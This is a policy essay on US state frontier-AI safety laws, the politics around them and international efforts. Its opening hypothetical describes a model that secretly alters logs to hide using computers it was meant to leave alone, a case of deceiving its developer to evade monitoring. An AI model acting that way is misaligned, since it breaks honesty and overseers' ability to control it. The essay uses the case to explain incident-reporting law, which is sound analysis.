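The company must first publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, including how it tests for dangerous capabilities, protects its model weights and manages the risks of using its own models internally. The company decides what to promise. For example, it might promise to test whether its models can help with biological weapons, and to suspend internal use of any model that evades monitoring until the company has found the cause. It must review the framework every year, and if it makes a material change,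 it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The company releases the model in March and publishes a transparency report. The report gives basic facts, such as the model's intended uses, and summarizes the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The company also sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, every three months unless it has set another reasonable schedule.

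On 1 June, engineers discover that the model has been altering logs while writing code for the company, to hide its use of computers it was supposed to leave alone. This can be a "critical safety incident" even though nobody has been hurt, because the definition includes a model that deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior. The deception must also show "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the company is the first to judge whether it does. If it does, the company has 15 days, until 16 June, to tell the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company would have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority.

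Now suppose the company reports nothing, keeps using the model and announces that none of its models has ever evaded its controls. An employee responsible for managing such risks tells the attorney general, and the act forbids the company to retaliate. The attorney general, who alone can sue for the fines, could allege three violations: failing to report, breaking the framework's promise to suspend internal use, and making a false statement. If the framework had never included that promise, there would be only two violations. Each carries a fine of up to $1 million, depending on its severity. If the court counted each of the three violations once, the fines would total at most $3 million, or 0.5 percent of the company's revenue. The act would not let the state order the company to stop using the model.

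### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before Wiener had rewritten SB 53. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, who later ran for Congress, sponsored it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, eight days after Trump's order against state AI laws. According to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), she and legislative leaders had agreed on changes that the legislature would pass in the new year. Hochul signed those amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

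The New York State Senate's amending bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed the original text and replaced it with one that follows California's closely, often word for word. The original covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in computing costs. The final version uses California's revenue test instead. It also has lower fines than the original and omits the independent audits and whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

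New York is stricter than California in other ways. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law and can write further rules on reporting and publication. Large developers must pay for the office and file a statement with it every two years naming their main owners. A small difference in wording could also matter, since California's framework must describe how a company "approaches" each subject, while New York's must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" it.

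The rewrite cost supporters of the original some of its penalties, but it gave them a regulator, which California's law lacks.

### Illinois and the yearly audit

Illinois included the audits that California had dropped. Representative Daniel Didech first proposed a broader bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, which combined audits of frontier developers with child protection plans for large chatbot providers. A competing bill by Senator Bill Cunningham, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have shielded developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The bill that passed, SB 315, leaves out both the chatbot rules and the liability shield.

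Secure AI Project spoke in favor of the bill in Springfield, the state capital. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, an industry group, objected that no company in the United States is accredited to audit frontier models. Secure AI Project's representative replied that ways to audit the developers exist, according to Beecher Local's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026). The bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to MeriTalk SLG. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it, according to the Daily Herald. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

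Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises or take no notes. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's transparency requirements, including the developer's own framework, and describes any material deviations. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the state.

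All three laws define catastrophic risk the same way, use the same thresholds, and require a report within 24 hours when lives are in imminent danger. They differ mainly in enforcement.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: AI Safety Measures Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors in the legislature | Scott Wiener | Andrew Gounardes, Alex Bores | Daniel Didech, Mary Edly-Allen |
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amendments 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
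| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Who is covered | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same as California |
| Published documents | Safety framework; report on each new model | Same, with the framework "in detail" | Same as California, plus audit reports |
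| Deadline for ordinary incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Power to write further rules | Only to accept equivalent federal rules on incidents | Yes | None stated |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes a common state model emerging. Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market (Dougherty 2026). The laws probably reach further, since people anywhere can read a framework on a company's website.

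### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025, while the California legislature was still debating SB 53, a sheriff's deputy came to Calvin's home with a subpoena from OpenAI, which also subpoenaed Encode. The subpoenas were part of OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk, who was challenging the company's plan to restructure away from its nonprofit origins. Calvin kept quiet about the subpoenas until Newsom had signed the bill, because he did not want the debate to become a story about Encode and OpenAI. On 10 October he accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics.

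*A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) gives both Encode's and OpenAI's accounts of their dispute. Calvin said that OpenAI had demanded all his private communications about SB 53. Encode refused to hand over any documents, and Calvin denied that Musk funded it. He also accused OpenAI of trying to weaken the bill. In a letter to Newsom's office, the company had asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the European Union's code of practice for AI. OpenAI already had such a federal agreement, so this might have exempted it from much of the law.

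Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had taken Musk's side in the lawsuit and had not fully disclosed its funding. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with OpenAI's competitors, and Kwon said subpoenas were a normal way to find out. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, he also said that having a sheriff deliver them was standard procedure and that OpenAI had never opposed SB 53, only suggested harmonizing it with other standards.

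NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that at least seven nonprofits that had criticized OpenAI received subpoenas. One was the Midas Project, a watchdog group run by Tyler Johnston in Oklahoma, which also supported SB 53. Johnston said he would gladly have told OpenAI that Musk did not fund him, but instead the company had in effect asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had talked to about the restructuring.

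The brief gave OpenAI a legitimate reason to ask Encode about Musk, but it does not explain why OpenAI needed Calvin's messages about SB 53, a California safety bill that had little to do with the restructuring. Even Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great". Still, OpenAI knew several of the recipients better as critics of its restructuring than as lobbyists, so SB 53 was probably not the main reason for the whole campaign.

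The subpoenas did not stop the bill, and the final text gave OpenAI little of what its letter requested. California may accept a federal standard in place of its own only for incident reports, and only if it is at least as strict. But the subpoenas harmed the recipients. Johnston later sought insurance against legal costs and every insurer refused him, at least one because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk, according to The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. An organization with three employees has to consider that risk before it sponsors another bill.

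### What companies have published

California's is the only one of the three laws in force, so there is less than a year of evidence on compliance. It is also hard to tell what the law has changed, because the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, as the legislature noted in the act. Secure AI Project had argued for the bill partly on the grounds that it required less than companies were already doing. Detailed frameworks from those companies are therefore weak evidence of the law's effect. Under the law, however, they can no longer withdraw a framework or quietly ignore it.

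In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) writes that Elon Musk's xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a "barebones" framework that describes its practices in cursory, general terms, although Musk often warns that superintelligence could threaten humanity's existence. Bullock, the LawAI lawyer who had also analyzed Trump's order, sees no realistic way for California to require as much detail as xAI's competitors usually provide. He still supports the law's light-touch approach. But the law puts a careful company at greater risk of fines than a careless one, because the state can fine a developer for breaking a specific promise but can enforce little against a developer that makes only vague promises.

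New York may do better because it requires detail and can write rules. But Bullock doubts, for practical and constitutional reasons, that a state financial regulator can supervise software companies in California very closely.

Incident reporting is even harder to judge because outsiders cannot tell how many incidents, if any, companies have reported. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state does not have to begin publishing anonymized summaries until January 2027.

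Bullock thinks the Illinois audits are well designed but likely to weaken in practice. Developers choose and pay their auditors, so auditors will compete to be the least demanding. The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" and have "demonstrated competence", but it does not explicitly authorize any state agency to define those terms or license auditors. In his view, the main deterrent to hiring an auditor who will approve anything is the chance of a lawsuit after something has gone wrong.

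The act's text gives two further reasons for doubt. The auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own framework, not whether the framework is adequate, so an audit could find that a company like xAI fully complied with a framework that requires very little. The state also receives the redacted report, so officials may not see the passages they need to check the auditor's work.

The underlying problem is that states have limited capacity to enforce these laws. California's Justice Department estimated that enforcing an earlier version of SB 53 would take eight employees and about $2 million a year, and said it could not absorb the cost. Bullock concludes that only the federal government could run a serious auditing program. It would still have to build one, since CAISI's $10 million a year would not go far either. Members of Congress have since copied parts of California's law into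 federal bills, which may be the law's most important effect.

### Americans for Responsible Innovation goes to the states

In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had done most of its work in Washington, announced a state operation with new staff. It plans to look for AI bills in all 50 states and offer to help lawmakers with those on frontier AI and on threats to workers and families, according to Route Fifty's *AI safety advocacy group launches new state-level effort*. Its president, Brad Carson, said the states could "no longer be treated as a secondary front", because the industry was already moving fast and spending heavily there.

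Carson also wanted to help legislators get ahead of industry campaigns and write "durable and constitutionally sound law". The Justice Department was looking for state AI laws to challenge, and a badly drafted one could set back the others. The group's choice of subjects also makes sense given the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July that would bar states from imposing their own transparency, auditing and incident reporting duties for catastrophic risk. If it passed, the new staff could still work on protections for workers and families, but they would have little left to do on the kind of law that California, New York and Illinois had written.

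## Alliances with populist conservatives

Safety organizations and populist conservatives, the part of Trump's coalition that distrusts large technology companies, both opposed the moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate struck in July 2025. Over the next year, several safety organizations tried to form a lasting alliance with the populists. The safety organizations had researchers, lawyers and draft bills, but hardly anyone whom Trump's voters knew. Populist podcast hosts, pastors and rally organizers could reach those voters, but the movement had few AI experts.

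AI safety organizations wanted allies whom a Republican president could not dismiss as Biden's friends. According to NBC News' *AI becomes a political wedge issue, creating odd bedfellows across parties*, the populists wanted rules for AI companies and help against the technology executives around Trump, whom Steve Bannon calls "broligarchs". The alliance also had an audience among voters in both parties. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* cites a 2025 Pew poll in which 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI.

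### What conservatives object to

Children are the easiest subject to legislate on. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas and former school counselor, opposed the moratorium because it would have undone a child protection law her legislature had just passed. Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, quotes her as saying that lawmakers must not "beta-test on our kids". (MAGA, short for "Make America Great Again", is Trump's movement.)

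Bannon talks more about work. He told Mitchell (2026), in *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’*, that AI was keeping people in their twenties out of administrative, managerial and junior technical jobs, and that this was reducing Trump's support among the young. The activist Charlie Kirk was less worried. He wrote that the jobs in danger belonged to elites and their children, according to Axios' *MAGA's AI juggling act* (2025).

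Amy Kremer objects to the companies themselves. She was a leader of the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that began in 2009, and later helped organize the rally that preceded the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. In her view, the billionaires who banned Trump from social media and silenced doubters during the pandemic now want no restrictions on what they do with AI.

Some religious conservatives object to the goal of building AI that surpasses humans. Brendan Steinhauser, another former Tea Party organizer, told Woolf that many evangelicals believe God gave people a special place on Earth and that nothing should supersede them. Joe Allen, who covered AI for Bannon's podcast *War Room*, called the attempt to build something greater than the human mind "among the most blasphemous endeavors". However, a group of ministers who wrote to the White House in May 2025 wanted AI development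 to speed up, as long as it was done responsibly.

| Objection | Overlap with concern about catastrophic risk | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to children | Developers should test products before release and pay for the damage they cause | A chatbot can be harmless to children and still help someone make a weapon |
| Lost jobs | People may lose their influence over society once AI does their work | AI can destroy jobs without being dangerous, and rules on layoffs would not make a model safer |
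| Distrust of technology companies | Companies cannot be left to police themselves | Some conservatives also distrust the officials and experts who would do the testing |
| Human uniqueness | Nobody should build superintelligence now | The objection would remain even if superintelligence were safe, and it has little to do with misuse |

Allen told Transformer that he never shared the "doomers'" belief that AI would lead to collective ruin, but that he found their warnings, even if exaggerated, compelling enough to build a social movement on. The public seems closer to Allen than to the safety field. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that people rank existential risk lowest among their concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on relationships.

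### Partners in 2025

Steinhauser runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit that tries to bring left and right together behind AI regulation. On 30 June 2025, the day before the Senate voted on the moratorium, the group launched a six-figure advertising campaign in Washington with different messages for each side, according to QOSHE's *New AI safety group launches ad buy to build right-left alliance* (2025). One advertisement used a clip of Ted Cruz asking Elon Musk about the odds of killer robots annihilating humanity.

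The group's later work was closer to what populists already worried about. In March 2026 it opened JobLoss.ai, a website whose count of job cuts linked to AI had passed 127,000 by April, according to the encyclopedia entry *Alliance for Secure AI*. It also went to churches. Michael Grayston, an evangelical pastor in Austin, hosted a discussion with the group's leader, then spoke at other churches and helped write educational materials for faith leaders, according to *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum* (Mickle, 2026). Mickle also reports that the Alliance receives donations from some people with ties to effective altruism.

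The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, came to AI through its work on marriage and children. Michael Toscano, who directs its technology program, told Mitchell that technology companies talked as if AI were fragile and in need of protection, when family life actually was. He proposed a government working group on technology and the family, and a council to connect religious Americans with Trump's science adviser. The Future of Life Institute had asked the White House for a very similar religious council in March 2025.

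In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would require developers of advanced AI to submit their systems to an Energy Department testing program before releasing them, or pay fines of at least $1 million a day. The program would study weapons as well as loss of control, which CAISI's duties left out. A month later, the two senators proposed banning AI companions for minors. Hawley could present both bills as ways to restrain technology companies, without using the security framing.

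On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further than the senators had, publishing a statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The signatories included Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Susan Rice, who had been Obama's national security adviser. Bannon was therefore willing to support a halt of a kind that was hard to argue for within the security framing.

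### Conservative reactions to the December 2025 order

Trump's order of 11 December against state AI laws tested these allies' influence. Opposition had begun in November, when news of the plan got out. In NBC News' *From Steve Bannon to Elizabeth Warren, bipartisan backlash erupts*, Max Bodach of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, predicted more "horseshoe" coalitions of center-left critics of technology companies, social conservatives and America First populists. After Trump signed the order, Hawley and Florida Governor Ron DeSantis were among the conservatives who objected, according to Mitchell. The Alliance for Secure AI also opposed it.

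Tim Estes, whose company AngelQ sells AI meant to make the internet safer for children, roughly described the split to Mitchell as populists worried about jobs, family conservatives, and China hawks on one side, and libertarians and the technology industry on the other. He guessed that the first three groups made up more than 80 percent of Trump's base. His business benefits from worry about children online, and his guess about the size of each faction doesn't show how many people would break with Trump over AI. Bannon conceded that the industry's side was "by far the strongest" on paper, because it had people inside the White House.

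Toscano said Trump's AI policy was unpopular because David Sacks represented Big Tech, according to Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*. An administration official told Mitchell that the subject was controversial only because of how people were pushing for it and "where those people come from".

Populist opposition changed the order but did not stop Trump from signing it. The White House revised the text after a backlash from Trump's base, according to Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming* (2026), which summarizes reporting by the Washington Post. Populists would have wanted the exemption for child safety laws, but it is unclear whether they influenced the order's milder treatment of California's frontier AI law.

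### New Orleans and the Pro-Human AI Declaration

In early January 2026, about 90 people met at a Marriott in New Orleans without knowing beforehand who else would be there. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, had invited church leaders, conservative academics, union officials, progressive organizers and MAGA media figures. The institute had first held a smaller trial meeting in Manhattan. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) reconstructs the New Orleans meeting from the accounts of participants, who had agreed not to reveal who attended.

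The institute invited nobody from the AI industry. Sam Altman and Elon Musk were among those who endorsed the principles it drew up at Asilomar, California, in 2017. Emilia Javorsky, a director at the institute, told Nguyen that it left companies out on purpose this time because their views tend to dominate any meeting they attend. Another co-founder, Anthony Aguirre, said the only body that could have restrained the companies, the US government, was now backing them.

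The participants agreed quickly, and at least 94 percent of them supported each position in the final text, though the institute had chosen them. The institute published the text on 4 March as *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which has 33 principles under five headings. Bannon, Beck, Rice, Bengio and Ralph Nader signed, along with the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America. By the institute's latest count, 908 people and 313 organizations have signed.

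Unlike the 2025 coalition letters against preemption, the declaration puts catastrophic risk first. Its opening section repeats the October demand on superintelligence almost word for word, and also calls for off-switches and a ban on AI designed to copy itself, improve itself or resist shutdown. The institute had asked the White House for much the same measures in March 2025 and got none of them. Most of the remaining principles reflect the priorities of the institute's partners, such as children's attachment to chatbots, faith communities, monopolies, free speech and a ban on legal personhood for AI.

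Signing a list of 33 principles doesn't show which ones a signatory would fight for. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a labor organization, attached a statement in which it supported the "spirit" of the principles, said that work had to be central, and warned against accepting AI adoption as inevitable.

The institute also paid for a poll of 1,004 likely voters, in which 69 percent wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. According to Future of Life Institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026), respondents chose between pairs of opposing statements. In one pair, 80 percent preferred humans in charge with strong oversight, and 10 percent preferred fast, lightly regulated AI. Few people would pick the second option as worded, so the poll is better evidence that voters find the principles inoffensive than that they care much about them.

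The declaration came with an advertising campaign called "Protect What's Human". *Strange Bedfellows* (2026) puts the campaign's cost at $8 million, but the article gives the wrong year for the New Orleans meeting, so the figure is uncertain. As a charity, the institute could not use the campaign to support candidates.

Randi Weingarten, the president of the teachers' union, told Nguyen that her union could press lawmakers on child safety on its own, but that lawmakers would be more nervous if other unions, religious groups and some conservatives joined in. Allen, who by then was working for an organization trying to build a pro-human movement, was more cautious. He said that nobody could "engineer" such a movement, only inspire one.

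### Humans First and the letter to Trump

Allen began discussing that organization, Humans First, in mid-2025 with Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang, who run the Center for AI Safety. Zhang and a colleague incorporated it in California in January 2026. It launched publicly in March with a right wing led by Kremer, whom Steinhauser had recommended for the role, and a left wing led by Alexander McCoy, who had organized events for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign.

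Humans First began with town halls. It asked politicians to refuse money from 11 "Big AI" companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, and from their large investors, according to Spitfire News. In Florida, Kremer took a group to the House speaker's office to demand a vote on DeSantis's AI Bill of Rights, which would have required a parent's permission for children to use companion chatbots. The state senate had passed the bill, but the speaker refused to hold a vote. The group lost its first campaign even though the subject was popular and Republicans held the governorship and the legislature. The White House had also tried to stop child safety bills on AI in Florida and Utah, according to The Daily Signal.

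In April the two wings separated. Humans First became a purely conservative group with Kremer as its chair, and the left wing began to form its own organization. Kremer told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that the two sides worked differently and even used different words. Allen, who had wanted a nonpartisan movement, left.

The new group's main effort was a letter to Trump in May with more than 60 signatories. They asked for an executive order requiring government testing and approval of potentially dangerous frontier models before release. According to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026), they compared such models to nuclear systems and aircraft, and said the most powerful could help to design bioweapons, break into infrastructure or manipulate financial markets. These are mostly misuse risks, which safety organizations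 had also emphasized to the White House a year earlier, but the remedy was far stronger than most of those organizations had been willing to propose.

The signatories are less impressive than their number. Bannon, Kremer and Toscano signed, but around three dozen signatories were church leaders, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* also names two people who work for safety organizations, Steinhauser and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute. Neither account mentions a sitting member of Congress.

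Axios reported that the prevailing view in the White House was the opposite, and that even officials who supported testing had backed away from requiring government approval. In June Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary framework. According to the think tank CEPA, developers would give officials access to frontier models 30 days before release, and the administration had dropped its early ideas for mandatory checks. Kremer claimed the order as a win.

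She had some grounds, since a voluntary check before release was more than the administration had offered in 2025. But Axios had reported before the order that officials were already considering several ways to tighten oversight as more powerful models appeared, so the letter may have made little difference. By August, a source familiar with the administration said that nobody in Humans First had "any access, visibility, or influence in the White House at all", according to Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026). Chris Barron, the group's spokesman, replied that the president would eventually understand what his base wanted.

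### The charge that Humans First is a front

In November 2025, Sacks complained about effective altruist "propaganda money" (Fortune, 2025). In March 2026, the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel applied the charge to Humans First, arguing in The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* that progressive donors had built a fake grassroots movement and recruited Allen to make regulation look conservative. He pointed out that Zhang and his colleague worked at the Center for AI Safety and that the group's website did not mention them. Sacks shared the article in a post that drew over 21 million views, and Musk called it "troubling", according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*.

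Other conservatives added evidence. The Daily Wire reported that the group used organizing software marketed to progressives. *The hidden left-wing network powering a 'conservative' rebellion* (Schmad, 2026) reported that the group had enlisted Green Party figures and Democratic-aligned activists for its July protests against data centers. The software is weak evidence, and any protest against a local data center is likely to include Democrats. Barron said that converting people had always been part of building MAGA.

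The Center for AI Safety created Humans First and lent it money, one of the group's organizers told NBC News in March. Kremer told Transformer in the summer that the group had not repaid the loan, but would not give the amount. Dustin Moskovitz's main foundation, Coefficient Giving, gave the center more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024, according to Transformer, which the foundation also funds. Schachtel puts the total at more than $12 million. Neither figure shows that any of Moskovitz's money reached Humans First.

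Humans First did not answer Transformer's question about whether it had other funders, and tax records cannot settle the question yet. A US nonprofit founded in January 2026 would not normally have to file its first annual tax return until 2027, and the public copy does not have to name donors.

Kremer said that she did not know Moskovitz, that the group had taken nothing from him, and that it had already separated from the center when she joined. The last claim is hard to reconcile with Steinhauser's account, in which people from the center asked him who could lead the conservative half. Allen said he had not been "head-hunted and stooged", and there is evidence for this, since he had spent years on Bannon's podcast attacking the idea of merging people with machines before anyone at the center approached him. The center replied to its critics that "the less influence [effective altruism]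 has on AI safety, the better".

Schachtel is right about where the group came from, and Humans First would have been wiser to say so on its website. His claim that the real aim is censorship has much less support, since the letter to Trump was about weapons, hacking and infrastructure. But the charge did damage, and Transformer argues that it played a significant part in the April split because Trump tends to distrust groups that are friendly with Democrats. Dropping the left wing did not end the attacks.

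### The objection from the left

Some progressives objected to the people they would have to work with. Kremer had promoted the false theory that Obama was born abroad and denied the result of the 2020 election. Her new Texas director, Cathy Latham, had signed a certificate claiming that Trump won Georgia that year. Before the July protest in Kenilworth, New Jersey, some progressives wrote to the local organizer, Renee Spaziani, about the group's conservative ties. She told Transformer that she learned of Kremer's role in the January 2021 rally only on the day of the protest, from a journalist.

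After attending a Humans First town hall in Manhattan, Spitfire News raised a more practical objection about who would enforce any laws such an alliance might pass. Federal rules would take effect under Trump, and officials like DeSantis might enforce state rules. Nearly everyone in the audience raised a hand when asked if they worried about mass surveillance, yet Humans First supported Florida's bill, which would probably have required adults to upload identity documents to prove their age.

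Spitfire News was writing before the letter appeared, but its objection also applies to the letter's main demand. Government approval of frontier models would let the administration decide which companies may release them. This administration had already used federal contracts to demand models free of "ideological bias", and it could use a licensing power the same way. A safety organization that supports mandatory approval needs a safeguard against this, such as an independent agency or published criteria. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill would at least give the power a basis in law, which an executive order would not.

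McCoy defended the alliance by saying that people could fight over other issues later, so long as they were not doing it "under the tyranny of Skynet", the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. Brad Carson, the former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, compared the coalition to the French resistance, which united ideological opponents against a common enemy. The comparison justifies working together but also implies that the partners will part once the immediate threat has passed.

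### Help beyond single votes

The most important question for safety organizations is whether these allies will still support them when the issue is frontier models rather than children, jobs or farms. Some evidence suggests they will. Bannon signed demands for a superintelligence ban and for government approval of models, both largely outside his usual subjects. Hawley included loss of control in a bill. Populist allies made it possible to ask Republicans for things that the organizations had mostly avoided in their own 2025 submissions.

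After the letter, however, Humans First turned to data centers, with a national day of protest in July and plans for a bus tour in September. In Kenilworth, more than 30 people protested against a data center, and those who spoke to Transformer knew little about the group beyond its name. Blocking data centers might slow AI down a little, but it doesn't make companies test their models. In October the group published an "America First AI Policy" that calls for export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). Safety organizations mostly support the export controls, but the visa restrictions come from the populists' long dispute with Silicon Valley over foreign workers and could also keep out safety researchers.

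Congress may also find a way to satisfy populists without doing much about catastrophic risk. Marsha Blackburn, whose reversal defeated the moratorium, has proposed a TRUMP AMERICA AI Act that would create a single federal rulebook and, she promises, protect children, creators, conservatives and communities. *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence*, from her office, says the bill would make data center operators pay for their own power and water infrastructure and turn Trump's order against "woke AI" in government into law. Estes thought the whole coalition except the technology donors could support the bill.

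Helping Republican lawmakers win elections can keep them interested in AI safety. In July 2026 the safety group Public First Action announced a $15 million project to support Republicans who had backed limits on AI, and Hawley was one of the first four it featured, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*.

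## Work with allied governments and international bodies

Populist allies gave safety organizations a way to reach Trump's voters. Other governments offered a way to make progress without the White House.

Foreign governments could keep testing frontier models. Britain's AI Security Institute is far better funded than CAISI, and its findings about an American model are useful everywhere. But Britain has no law requiring developers to hand over models, so the institute's tests depend on the voluntary cooperation of foreign companies.

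Allied governments could also set conditions for selling AI in their markets. European rules, like California's, may change what a developer does everywhere. However, the developer could delay its European releases or ask the White House to threaten tariffs.

Middle powers, states with influence but no leading AI developer, could also act together, but they have limited leverage. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* describes a June 2026 meeting at the British High Commission in Ottawa, where reporters could quote speakers but not name them. One policy adviser said that if Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen", because Canada did not have the chips to back up the demand. Carney had urged middle powers in January to work together against greater ones, but in the week of the Ottawa meeting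 he reportedly agreed that the United States could lead an international coalition on AI.

### European rules and the testing institutes

Safety researchers were working on the European Union's rules before Trump took office, so this work was not a response to him. In autumn 2024 the European Commission picked independent experts to draft a code of practice for general-purpose AI. Yoshua Bengio led one working group, and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute, was vice-chair of another. The code came out in July 2025 and asks developers of the most capable models to assess several severe risks, including loss of control. Signing is voluntary, but the code helps companies meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. This was a better result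 than safety organizations got from Washington that summer.

Britain and Canada also kept paying for research that CAISI's new duties did not cover. In July 2025 the British institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control. Its partners included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and the charity Schmidt Sciences. The fund suggests that renaming the British institute affected its research less than the Center for AI Policy had feared.

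The international network of AI safety institutes also changed its name. Ten members, including the United States, launched it in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) promised "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety". According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, with Britain as coordinator.

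This change only partly supports the view that allies copy American wording, because Britain dropped the word "safety" days after Vance's speech in Paris but almost four months before the United States did. The network then chose a name with neither "safety" nor "security". UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) still lists the United States as a member, and the neutral name probably made it easier for the country to stay. The members also continued their technical work, later meeting in Seoul and publishing a document on best practice in testing, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. Shared methods help institutes compare results but do not oblige anyone to act on bad ones.

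The summits moved further from their original focus on safety. The series began as the AI Safety Summit, but the February 2026 meeting in New Delhi was called the AI Impact Summit, and India's government centered the program on economic development and wider access to AI. Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) recalls the organization's warning after New Delhi that AI governance was "drifting into a void". The organization works on human rights, so its complaint is not only about catastrophic risk. Still, safety organizations had lost the one regular meeting of governments that had started with their concerns.

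### ControlAI's campaign in the British Parliament

ControlAI started contacting British politicians in December 2024, a month before Trump's inauguration, so its campaign wasn't a response to his policies either. About three employees meet with individual lawmakers, tell them that AI could cause human extinction and ask them to sign a short statement. Signatories agree that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and that Britain should keep its promise to introduce binding regulation of powerful AI.

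According to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, 125 politicians had signed in support of ControlAI's campaign by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Nearly half of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting.

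The essay calls this one of the fastest campaigns of its kind in recent British history. Its two writers disclose that they belong to a community that some ControlAI staff founded and that works with ControlAI. Their figures support a more modest conclusion if only members of the House of Commons are counted.

| Campaign | Aim | MPs who signed | Time | MPs per month | Total staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
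| ControlAI | Binding rules on powerful AI | About 46 | 16 months | About 3 | 9–15 |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature law | 192 | About 5.5 years | About 3 | About 15, mostly volunteers |
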